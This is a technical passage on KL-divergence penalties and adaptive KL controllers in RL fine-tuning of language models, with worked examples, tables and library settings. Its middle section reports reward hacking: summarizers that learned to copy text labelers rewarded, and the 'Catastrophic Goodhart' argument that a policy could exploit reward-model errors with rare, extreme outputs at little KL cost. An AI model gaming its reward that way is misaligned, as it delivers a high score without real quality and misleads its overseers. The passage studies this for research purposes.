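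This works only if $n$ counts episodes. The code names the argument `n_steps`, and OpenDILab's *kl controller*, a later port, documents it as the number of training steps taken. Someone who took that literally and passed 1 after each update, with a horizon of 10,000, would limit the change in $\beta$ to 0.002% per update. Doubling $\beta$ would then take about 35,000 updates, so it would be effectively fixed. PyTorch describes the horizon in its own port as a scaling factor for how aggressively the coefficient changes, without specifying that a larger horizon makes it change more slowly.

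### Targets and results

Ziegler and colleagues used the controller for the style tasks and a fixed $\beta$ for summarization. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred the trained model to the original.

| Task | Response length | Setting | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, simulated labels | 24 tokens | target of 8 nats | not applicable |
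| Sentiment, human labels | 24 tokens | target of 10 nats | 88% |
| Descriptiveness, human labels | 24 tokens | target of 6 nats | 86% |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | up to 75 tokens | fixed $\beta$ of 0.03 | 96% |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | up to 75 tokens | fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 | 91% |

The targets are sums over the whole response, which works out to 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token. These are substantial distances. If a policy sampled from the reference model but kept only responses in a preferred set, and that set held one in $N$ of the reference model's responses, the KL to the reference would be $\log N$. A KL of 6 nats corresponds to keeping one response in about 400, 8 nats to one in 3,000, and 10 nats to one in 22,000.

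In the simulated task, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labelers. Because the true reward was known, Ziegler and colleagues could test how many comparisons a reward model needs. They trained a smaller, 124-million-parameter model with five seeds per setting and held the KL at 8 nats. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons, training on the learned reward reached nearly the same true reward as reinforcement learning on the classifier itself. The controller was meant for experiments like this, since a difference in reward between runs at equal KL cannot come from one run having moved further from the original model.

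They also plotted reward against KL for this task. Reward kept rising as the policy moved further from the reference model, but the samples became less natural. After two million episodes, the trained policies still earned well below the best reward possible at their KL, though longer training closed most of that gap.

The summarization results show that a penalty for moving away from the reference model does not correct what the labelers reward. Labelers strongly preferred the trained models' summaries to the human-written reference summaries, but the models had mostly learned to copy. They copied whole 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries. Labelers still slightly preferred a baseline that used the first three sentences of the text to the trained models. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test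 of accuracy. Copied sentences are fluent and on topic, so a penalty for unusual text would probably do little to prevent them.

### The optimal policy and the price of a nat

For a given $\beta$, the best possible policy has an exact formula. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

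Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting for $r$ in the expected modified reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy's probability for each response is therefore proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Lambert calls this distribution the "reward-tilted reference". It stays close to the reference model when $\beta$ is large and concentrates on the responses with the highest reward when $\beta$ is small.

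With a KL target, the user instead sets a limit of $B$ nats on the policy's KL from the original model and seeks the highest average reward within it. The solution has the same form, with $\beta$ as the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the value at which the policy's KL equals $B$. If $B$ increased slightly, the best achievable average reward would increase by $\beta$ per extra nat. The controller searches for this value by raising $\beta$ when the KL is above $B$ and lowering it when the KL is below $B$.

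For example, suppose that, for every prompt, the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimal policy then has an average reward of $1/\beta$ and a KL of $1/(2\beta^2)$, so the highest average reward within a KL limit of $B$ nats is $\sqrt{2B}$, which rises more slowly as $B$ grows. At 6 nats, $\beta$ is 0.29 and the average reward is 3.5 standard deviations. At 10 nats, $\beta$ is 0.22 and the average reward is 4.5 standard deviations.

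The same formulas show that a fixed $\beta$ is a poor predictor of a run's final KL. The optimal KL is 50 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and 556 nats at $\beta = 0.03$, which is more than 7 nats per token for a 75-token summary. A real run would end far below 556 nats, because training would finish first and real rewards do not follow a normal distribution that far from the mean. The final KL depends on the optimizer, the length of training and chance, which would explain why seeds with the same $\beta$ ended at different KLs.

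Runs with a fixed $\beta$ all maximize the same objective but may end at different distances from the reference model. The controller brings runs to about the same distance but with different values of $\beta$, so their objectives differ. The final $\beta$ also doesn't equal the true marginal reward per nat of KL if the policy is still far from optimal, as the policies in the simulated task were after two million episodes.

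The KL target applies to the average over prompts. The penalty coefficient is the same for every prompt, so the policy moves further from the reference model on prompts where the reward varies more. A batch average of 6 nats can include some prompts at 1 nat and others at 20.

### What a fixed budget does not guarantee

A KL budget limits how much the policy's responses differ on average from the reference model's. Whether it also limits the harm from a faulty reward model depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward model's score as a response's true quality plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero and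 no gain in true quality.

The proof uses a policy that almost always behaves like the reference model but occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. Suppose the reference model's chance of exceeding a score $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. A policy that exceeds 10,000 in one response out of a thousand raises its average score by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.02 nats. If the chance of exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the same change would require a KL of nearly 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that with a light-tailed score, limiting the KL limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does.

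With a heavy-tailed reward, $Z(x)$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so there is no optimal policy and no $\beta$ at which the policy's KL would exactly equal its limit. The reference controller would not help either, because a policy like the one in the proof has a KL far below a target of 6 nats, so the controller would weaken the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues discuss the rule of Ziegler et al. directly. If training holds the KL at a finite value, true quality cannot rise above some limit, and they think it would probably end up no better than the reference model's. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits an error and how extreme each exploit is. Within a fixed KL, it can make its exploits more extreme by either exploiting less often or letting quality fall. When the score is already high, it loses less by giving up quality. This argument is informal.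 The theorem proves that the bad policies exist, but not that training would find them.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, and the results were fairly reassuring. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests a light tail. Its scores for random token sequences were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so worse ones could exist.

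Kwa and colleagues had to assume that the error is independent of quality, as well as light-tailed, to guarantee that true quality keeps rising as $\beta$ falls. They think real reward models violate the independence assumption. In one of their examples, errors occur only on responses of middling quality. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for ever higher scores still brings average quality back to where it started, because the highest scores all go to overrated middling responses. The copied summaries of 2019 also fit this pattern, as the reward rose with a feature that had little to do with a summary's quality.

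### Pixelis: a PID controller with two reference models

*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) uses a more elaborate controller to train an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos with tools for zooming, tracking objects and reading text. The controller targets a mean of 0.15 nats per token, with a permitted range of 0.10 to 0.20, whereas the 2019 targets were sums over the response.

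The controller is of the PID type (proportional, integral, derivative), which responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the change in the error. Lambert traces the use of PID controllers on penalty coefficients to work by Stooke and colleagues on safe reinforcement learning in 2020. Zhou's rule is

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\left[1 + 0.30\,e_t + 0.05\,I_t + 0.10\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\right],$$

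where $e_t$ is the KL minus its target and $I_t$ is the sum of past errors. As in the 2019 rule, the bracket multiplies the old $\beta$, so each term acts one level higher than its name suggests. The "proportional" term accumulates in $\log\beta$ and does the work of the 2019 controller, the "derivative" term supplies true proportional control, and the "integral" term accumulates twice.

A sum of past errors can keep raising $\beta$ long after the KL has returned to its target. Zhou therefore limits $I_t$ to between −5 and 5 and $\beta$ to between 0.001 and 100, and smooths the measured KL over time. Even so, the accumulated term can change $\beta$ by 25% in one step, compared with 2% for the whole 2019 rule. If the KL stayed at 0.20, the term would take 100 steps to grow that large.

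Zhou applies the same gains and target in two phases with different reference models. In the first, the reference is a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the controller is a reference controller in the sense of Ziegler et al. In the second, the model keeps learning while it answers unlabelled test questions, and the reference is a moving average of its weights. After each update, the average keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the model's current weights, so it mostly reflects the last few hundred updates.

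During the second phase, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5% over 8,000 updates, with a median KL of about 0.16 nats per token. Without KL control, the KL exceeded 0.40 and accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence that some control was necessary, but it does not show that a PID rule was better than a simpler one. The reported KL measures the distance to the moving average, so the model could have moved far from the supervised model over 8,000 updates while the KL stayed near 0.16. Zhou's supplement gives a limit of 0.2 relative to the frozen model for both phases, but the loss for the second phase penalizes only the KL to the moving average.

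### Direct-OPD: a reference penalty without a KL target

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model but does not adjust it based on measured KL. Its method, Direct-OPD, trains a small model with reinforcement learning, which takes little compute, and then transfers what that model learned to a larger student model.

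The transfer uses the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. If a model is optimal for some reward, then

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

so comparing the small model before and after its training recovers the reward, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt. For each token, the student's reward is how much more likely the small model became to choose it. The student's penalty is $\beta$ times its KL to its own starting model.

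The unknown scale makes a fixed $\beta$ hard to choose. The recovered reward is the original one divided by the small model's own KL coefficient, and nobody can read that coefficient off the two sets of weights. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the student's $\beta$ with the rule

$$\beta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\beta_t\,(1 + 0.01\,\mathrm{sgn}(\bar r_t)),\; 0.5,\; 2.5\big),$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the average reward over the student's most likely tokens in the batch and sgn is its sign. When the average is positive, $\beta$ rises by 1% to keep the student from exaggerating what the small model learned. When it is negative, $\beta$ falls by 1% so that the student can move more freely. Going from one end of the range to the other takes 162 steps.

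This controller aims for an average reward of zero, and the KL to the student's starting model can settle at any value. But an average reward of zero also has a meaning in terms of KL. Writing $\pi_{\text{before}}$ and $\pi_{\text{after}}$ for the small model before and after its training, and averaging over all tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}}{\pi_{\text{before}}}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{before}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{after}}).$$

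The average is zero when the student is equally far from both versions of the small model. The rule therefore steers towards a balance between two divergences, neither of which $\beta$ penalizes. The balance is approximate because Direct-OPD uses only the student's most likely tokens.

Direct-OPD raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 48.3% to 58.3% after about four hours of training on eight A100 GPUs. In tests with fixed coefficients, the best $\beta$ depended on which small model and student were paired, and a higher average reward did not reliably mean better accuracy. With the adaptive rule, the average reward moved towards zero after an initial correction, as intended. Feng and colleagues interpret a large average reward as a sign that the student may have drifted to text to which both versions of the small model assign low probability, where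 comparing the two versions is no longer a reliable guide.

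## One small problem solved under both controllers

If a policy has only one adjustable parameter, a few lines of algebra show where the policy ends up under each penalty and how fast it gets there. The reference controller determines where the policy stops, while the update controller determines only how fast it moves.

### A policy with one adjustable number

Let the policy pick a number $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, where training can change only the mean. The reference model is the same distribution with mean 0, and the policy starts there. The reward for picking $x$ is $ax$, with $a$ positive, so the expected reward is $a\mu$ and a higher mean is always better. The KL divergence between two such policies is half the squared gap between their means:

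$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2.$$

The KL is the same in both directions. A KL to the reference of 8 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues targeted in their simulated task, puts the mean at 4. A KL per update of 0.01 nats, the middle of the three targets that Schulman and colleagues tested, corresponds to a step of 0.141 in the mean. We assume that every round of training finds the exact maximum of its objective. The coefficient on the KL to the reference is $\beta_{\text{ref}}$, and the coefficient on the KL per update is $\beta_{\text{upd}}$.

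With only the reference penalty, training maximizes $a\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_{\text{ref}}\,\mu^2$, which peaks at $\mu = a/\beta_{\text{ref}}$. To hold the KL to the reference at 8 nats, the reference controller must bring $\beta_{\text{ref}}$ to $a/4$. The previous policy does not appear in this objective, so nothing limits the size of a single update. If $\beta_{\text{ref}}$ is $a/4$ from the start, the first update moves the mean from 0 straight to 4, and it stays there.

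With only the per-update penalty, training maximizes $a\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_{\text{upd}}(\mu - \mu_{\text{old}})^2$, which peaks at $\mu_{\text{old}} + a/\beta_{\text{upd}}$. A target of 0.01 nats requires $\beta_{\text{upd}} = 7.07a$, and each update then adds 0.141 to the mean. The mean keeps growing because the reward rises with it indefinitely and the objective does not include the reference model. After $N$ updates, the KL to the reference is $0.01N^2$ nats. It passes 8 nats at the 29th update and reaches 100 nats at the 100th, while the update controller measures 0.01 nats at every update.

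The first update is the same under both penalties because the snapshot and the reference model are still identical. With a coefficient of $a/4$, it moves the mean to 4. The second update leaves the mean at 4 under the reference penalty, but moves it to 8 under the per-update penalty, putting the policy 32 nats from the reference model.

A jump of 8 nats works only because the example uses exact averages. Real training estimates them from samples of the previous policy, weighted by the probability ratio. For these normal distributions, the average squared ratio is $e^{2d}$ after an update of $d$ nats, and the effective sample size is roughly the batch size divided by that average. For a batch of 2,000 samples, the effective sample size is about 1,960 after an update of 0.01 nats. After an update of 8 nats, the average squared ratio is 8.9 million, so the effective sample size is much less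 than one.

### Destination and speed

With both penalties in the objective, the new mean is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{a + \beta_{\text{upd}}\,\mu_{\text{old}}}{\beta_{\text{ref}} + \beta_{\text{upd}}}.$$

The mean converges to $a/\beta_{\text{ref}}$, whatever $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ is. Each update multiplies the remaining gap by $\beta_{\text{upd}}/(\beta_{\text{ref}}+\beta_{\text{upd}})$, so for a fixed reference coefficient $\beta_{\text{ref}}$, a larger per-update coefficient $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ makes convergence slower.

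Take $\beta_{\text{ref}} = a/4$ and $\beta_{\text{upd}} = 6.82a$, which makes the first step 0.141 again. The gap then shrinks by about 3.5% per update. The KL to the reference, in nats, develops as follows under the three arrangements, all with fixed coefficients:

| Updates | Reference penalty only | Per-update penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.73 |
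| 29 | 8 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 8 | 100 | 7.6 |
| 300 | 8 | 900 | 8.0 |

Each update changes the policy less as it converges. By the 100th update, the KL per update has fallen from 0.01 to 0.000008 nats. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a similar effect in unusually long reinforcement learning runs on language models, where the KL term can come to dominate the loss and the updates shrink. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent snapshot of the policy and restart the optimizer.

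In the example, each such reset moves the mean that the policy approaches 4 further from the original model's. After three resets the policy approaches a mean of 16, which is 128 nats from the original model, although its KL to the newest reference never exceeds 8. A reference model that is replaced occasionally during training acts like a previous policy that is updated less often.

A fixed reference penalty can look like slow learning. *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write programs for Nvidia's graphics chips, compared a reference coefficient of 0.001 with none and found that the reward levelled off with the penalty. The paper interprets this as the penalty slowing learning down. The example suggests another interpretation, because its penalized run starts about as fast as an unpenalized run with the same limit on updates, then levels off lower. One comparison can't settle which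 happened in *Kevin*. Instead of the penalty, its training run used clipping of the gradient's size to control instability, which limits how fast the policy changes but not where it ends up.

### Two controllers that wait for each other

The table keeps both coefficients fixed. An update controller would lower $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ as the steps shrink, so the mean would reach 4 sooner. If it held the KL per update at exactly 0.01, this would take 29 updates. The mean would then stop moving, the measured KL per update would be close to zero, and the 2017 rule would halve $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ after every update. After twenty more updates, the coefficient would be a million times smaller. If the reward's slope $a$ then doubled, the optimal mean would move from 4 to 8, and the policy would jump there in one update with a KL of 8 nats.

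The reference controller has a different problem, which depends on how quickly the policy responds. Without a per-update penalty, the KL adjusts to $\beta_{\text{ref}}$ immediately, so the 2019 rule approaches its target smoothly, and near the target each update removes about a fifth of the remaining error. With $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ fixed at $6.82a$, the policy lags behind changes in $\beta_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose $\beta_{\text{ref}}$ starts at $a/4$, the correct value for 8 nats. The KL starts at zero, so the rule lowers $\beta_{\text{ref}}$ while the KL climbs. When the KL passes 8 nats, after 42 updates, $\beta_{\text{ref}}$ is down to 45% of its correct value. The KL keeps rising to 13.8 nats at about the 71st update before it starts to fall.

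A lower gain would reduce the overshoot, and so would a target that starts low and rises during training.

### How small updates add up

The growth to 100 nats in 100 updates depends on every step pointing the same way. With more than one adjustable number, the mean becomes a vector and the KL is half the squared length of the gap. If $N$ updates each have a KL of $d$, then the KL between the first and last policies is

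$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{total}} = d\,\big[N + N(N-1)\,c\big],$$

where $c$ is the average cosine of the angle between pairs of steps. When all steps point in one direction, $c = 1$ and the total is $N^2 d$. When the directions are random and independent, $c$ averages zero and the total is about $Nd$. In a straight line it is therefore the square root of the KL that adds up, while on a random path it is the KL itself.

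Even slight alignment between steps matters in a long run. With 1,000 updates of 0.01 nats each, steps in random directions give about 10 nats, and steps in a straight line give 10,000. An average cosine of 0.01 between steps, which would be hard to notice in any two of them, gives 110 nats.

The early updates in Hugging Face's reproduction of the 2019 training had a KL of about 0.01 nats per response, the same as in the example. If every update of that size moved the policy in the same direction, it would reach the 6-nat target in 25 updates, and if the directions were random, it would take about 600. A style run had about 1,950 updates, so even a policy that moved at random would have needed something to keep it near the reference model.

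Changing the update controller's target has a limited effect on this. If the steps follow a straight line, the three targets tested in 2017 (0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 nats) take the policy past 8 nats at the 52nd, 29th and 17th update respectively. Raising the target tenfold reduces the number of updates by a factor of about three.

### Can the 2017 rule cycle for ever?

With only the per-update penalty, the KL per update in the example is $a^2/(2\beta_{\text{upd}}^2)$, so doubling $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ divides it by four. At a target of 0.01, the 2017 rule leaves the coefficient unchanged only when the KL is between 0.0067 and 0.015 nats. The upper end of that range is 2.25 times the lower, so a fourfold change can skip the range entirely. If the KL is 0.016, the rule doubles $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ and the next KL is 0.004. That is too low, so the rule halves $\beta_{\text{upd}}$, the KL returns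 to 0.016, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

If the starting coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale, about 58% of runs settle and 42% cycle. The cycle does little damage. Its two readings average 0.01, and the mean advances by 0.134 per update instead of 0.141, so after 100 updates the KL to the reference is 90 nats rather than 100.

RLlib's constants can't produce a cycle here. Its rule leaves $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ unchanged when the KL is between 0.005 and 0.02 nats. Halving $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ multiplies a KL below 0.005 by four, which cannot raise it above 0.02. Raising $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ by half divides a KL above 0.02 by 2.25, which cannot lower it below 0.005. This control is less precise, because the KL can settle at half or double the target. After 100 updates in a straight line, the KL to the reference could be anything from 50 to 200 nats. In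 the forum thread *Diffrences between the PPO implementation and the origonal PPO paper*, the maintainer called the difference between the two rules marginal, which is right in this example. Keeping the paper's thresholds and changing $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2 would also prevent the cycle, and would keep the KL in a narrower range.

In real training, the KL probably responds less sharply to $\beta_{\text{upd}}$, because clipping and a limited number of gradient steps also limit how far the policy moves. Doubling $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ may therefore reduce the KL by less than a factor of four. If the KL varies as $1/\beta_{\text{upd}}^p$, the 2017 rule cannot cycle when $p$ is below about 1.17, and RLlib's cannot when $p$ is below about 3.4. A weaker response would fit Schulman and colleagues' report that updates far from the target were rare, though they may not have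 counted 0.016 as far from 0.01.

The two rules also recover differently from a sudden change. If the reward becomes ten times larger during a run, the next update has a KL of 1 nat, a hundred times the target. The 2017 rule brings this down to 0.016 by doubling the coefficient three times, and then starts to cycle. RLlib's rule increases it five times and settles at 0.017.

With only a reference penalty, the same change would move the destination from 4 to 40, where the KL is 800 nats, and the policy would move there at once. The 2019 rule can raise $\beta_{\text{ref}}$ by at most 2% per update, so it would need more than 110 updates to bring the KL back near 8.

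### Mirror descent with a fixed anchor

The version of the example with two penalties is a special case of a known algorithm. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied magnetic mirror descent, which chooses each new policy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[q_t(x)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

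Here $q_t(x)$ is the expected return of action $x$, and $\rho$ is a fixed policy, the "magnet", that attracts every new one. The temperature $\alpha$ corresponds to $\beta_{\text{ref}}$. The step size $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\beta_{\text{upd}}$, so a larger step size means a weaker penalty on the update. The solution is

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \big[\pi_t\,\rho^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

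Substituting the normal distributions and $q_t(x) = ax$ gives the same formula for $\mu_{\text{new}}$, with variance 1. The best policy of any shape is therefore a normal distribution with variance 1, so fixing the variance in the example did not change the solution.

Sokota and colleagues proved that each update multiplies the policy's divergence from the solution by at most $1/(1+\alpha\eta)$, provided the step size is not too large. For the numbers in the table, this bound is 0.965. The KL in the example shrinks faster, by a factor of 0.931 per update, because the gap in means shrinks by 0.965 and the KL is proportional to the square of that gap. The limit on the step size matters in games, where each player's best action depends on what the other is learning. With $\alpha = 0$ there is no anchor, and the simplest form of the method is known to diverge or cycle in two-player games.

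Because of the anchor, the policy in the example stops at $a/\beta_{\text{ref}}$ even though a higher mean would earn more. In a game, the players reach a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player acts somewhat randomly instead of always playing the best response. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent to train agents for games with hidden information, notes that a fixed anchor, or magnet, therefore leaves the final strategy somewhat exploitable. Its magnet is the uniform distribution, so the first penalty is an entropy bonus, and PPO-style clipping replaces the second. Ziegler and colleagues also combined an anchor penalty with PPO clipping in 2019, using a language model as the anchor.

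One experiment by Sokota and colleagues comes close to comparing an update controller with a pair of penalties. They modified RLlib's PPO by replacing its adaptive penalty with a non-adaptive one in the reverse direction. They set both coefficients on a schedule that weakened the pull of the magnet and made the updates smaller as training went on. The original and modified versions each played against themselves for 10 million time steps in two board games with hidden moves, and then a separately trained opponent tried to beat them. A score of 1 means that the opponent always wins.

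| Method | 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with RLlib's defaults | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Ray's source code shows no entropy bonus among those defaults, so PPO had a controlled speed but no anchor. Its score did not improve reliably between 1 million and 10 million steps. However, the researchers tuned the timetable for their own method and left PPO at its defaults, so the gap does not cleanly measure the anchor's contribution. They left feedback control of the two coefficients to future work.

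### The policy that samples and the policy that limits the step

The example uses exact averages, so it doesn't matter which policy collected the data. The previous policy is only the point from which the penalty measures the step. In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2022) showed that the policy that collects the data and the policy from which the step is measured can also be different in real training. PPO uses $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for both. The probability ratio has to contain the policy that sampled the data, but the penalty or clipping can use any recent policy. They call the first the behavior policy and the second the proximal policy, and they wrote versions of both PPO objectives in which the two can differ.

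They tested this on 16 video games by delaying the data, so that each batch came from a policy several iterations old. Ordinary PPO got worse even with short delays, whichever of the two policies was used as $\pi_{\text{old}}$. When the ratio used the sampling policy and a recent policy limited the update, performance hardly fell until the data was about eight iterations old, which is more than 500,000 time steps.

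The example shows why measuring KL from a stale sampling policy slows learning. If the data is eight updates old, the new policy is nine steps away from the sampling policy. At 0.141 per step, the KL between them is 0.81 nats. An update controller that held this KL at 0.01 would make the policy move nine times more slowly. Hilton and colleagues found that this extra restraint was unnecessary when the data was slightly stale but helped when it was very stale. A penalty towards the reference model may also help, since *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that it can stabilize language-model training on data from much older policies.

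How fast the mean moves depends on the age of the proximal policy. If the penalty is always measured from a snapshot $k$ updates old, then with the same $\beta_{\text{upd}}$ the mean advances by $a/\beta_{\text{upd}}$ every $k$ updates instead of every update. If training never replaces the snapshot, the snapshot is a reference model, and the policy stops moving. The two penalties are the extremes of snapshot age, and the periodic resets in *Scaling Up RL* fall between them.

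Age also explains why a per-update KL target chosen for one batch size doesn't suit another. Cutting the batch to a quarter of its size gives four updates for the same amount of data. If each update still moves the mean by 0.141, the mean moves four times as far in total, and the policy's KL to the starting point is 16 times as large.

Hilton and colleagues corrected for this by using a moving average of the policy's weights as the proximal policy and keeping its age constant in time steps. Together with changes to the learning rate and other settings, this kept the final score within 0.052 (on a scale where 1 is roughly the best achievable) while the batch size varied 256-fold. The learning rate change mattered most. The age correction made a small difference because the algorithm they used for this test is not very sensitive to the strength of its KL penalty.

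### KL growth measured in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained GPT-3 models with PPO, mostly without a penalty towards the reference model. The KL to the reference grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as in the example. By the formula for adding up steps, this means the updates mostly pointed in the same direction. When they added the penalty with higher coefficients, the KL levelled off, as it does in the table's column for both penalties.

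They also point out that PPO's limit on each update considerably slows the growth of the KL to the reference, even though that limit does not involve the reference model. In the example, a tighter limit shortens the steps but leaves the curve quadratic.

To see what the growth does to quality, Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. With $D$ for the square root of the KL to the reference, the true score after training against an imitation followed

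$$R(D) = D\,(u - v\log D),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are constants for a given reward model. The score first rises and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats this as the closest experimental precedent for its own work, and describes the rise as proportional to the square root of the KL. The example rises in the same way, since its reward is $a\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, but it has no decline because its reward is never wrong.

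With an update controller alone, the policy reaches the peak score and continues past it, because $D$ grows in proportion to the number of updates when the steps follow a straight line. Dividing the target KL per update by four doubles the number of updates needed to reach the peak but does not change the peak's height or position.

A reference controller can stop the policy near the peak if the user knows the right KL. In these experiments, though, ending the run at that KL would have worked just as well. The true score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, whatever the penalty, so Gao and colleagues compare the penalty to early stopping. At a given KL, the penalty raised the imitation's score but not the true one. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

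They also used the addition rule to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model during a run. If a run covers the distance $D$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the true score rises by $vD\log k$. They assumed that the stages continue in one direction, so that square roots of KL add up. Four stages of 0.5 nats each would then end 8 nats from the start, compared with about 2 nats if their directions were random. They had not yet tested this assumption across several stages.

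### Where a language model departs from the example

Real updates stop well short of the exact maximum, so the learning rate and the number of gradient steps limit how fast the policy moves, and $\beta$ may have little effect. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports measurements from training language models that run the same layers several times. In a successful run on school mathematics problems, the KL to the reference grew from 0.013 to 0.084. In a run on harder problems, it reached only 0.003. In four other runs with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, it stayed near 0.0002, even after up to 421 optimizer steps.

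A language model also has a separate distribution for each text it might continue, and all of them share the same weights, so a step that raises the reward on one prompt also moves the policy on others, sometimes for no gain. Gao and colleagues note that changes unrelated to the reward can increase the KL, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. In the example, the KL to the reference determines the reward exactly, whereas two language models at 8 nats can behave quite differently.

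Finally, a probability cannot grow without limit as a mean can. Suppose the reward always favours a token to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.5. With only a per-update penalty, the token's probability approaches 1 and the KL to the reference rises towards a limit of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The quadratic growth therefore flattens out even without an anchor. By then the policy has lost nearly all of its variety, and the KL per update falls towards zero because the probabilities can hardly change any more.

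## TRL and TorchRL: two KL targets in one library

The PPO configuration of TRL 0.11.4, Hugging Face's library for training language models, has two KL targets with nearly identical names. The setting `target`, 6.0 by default, is the target for an adaptive controller that adjusts $\beta$. The setting `target_kl`, 1.0 by default, is used for early stopping. According to Hugging Face's documentation for that version, an update stops if the KL exceeds `target_kl` by more than 50%. Hugging Face does not specify in its description of either setting which two policies the KL compares.

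### Which KL each target refers to

In a reposted copy of Hugging Face's trainer code, the controller receives a metric called `objective/kl`. The trainer computes it by subtracting the reference model's log-probability of each sampled token from the current policy's, summing the differences over the response and averaging over the batch. This is the KL to the reference, on the same scale that Ziegler and colleagues use. Early stopping uses a different metric, `policy/policykl`, which is the previous policy's log-probability minus the current policy's, averaged over tokens. This is the $k_1$ estimate of the KL per update.

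| | `target` | `target_kl` |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Policies | current policy and reference model | previous policy and current policy |
| Scale | sum over the response | mean per token |
| On by default | yes | no |
| If the KL is too high | raises $\beta$ for later batches | ends training on this batch |
| If the KL is too low | lowers $\beta$ | does nothing |

The early-stopping limit of 1.0 is much looser than it looks next to the controller's target of 6.0, because the two use different scales. Early stopping triggers above 1.5 nats per token, which is 36 nats for a 24-token response. A single update could therefore move the policy six times as far as the controller's target for the whole run without triggering a stop.

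TRL has no adaptive penalty on the KL per update, so it does not implement the 2017 rule. When early stopping is off, clipping is the main limit on a single update.

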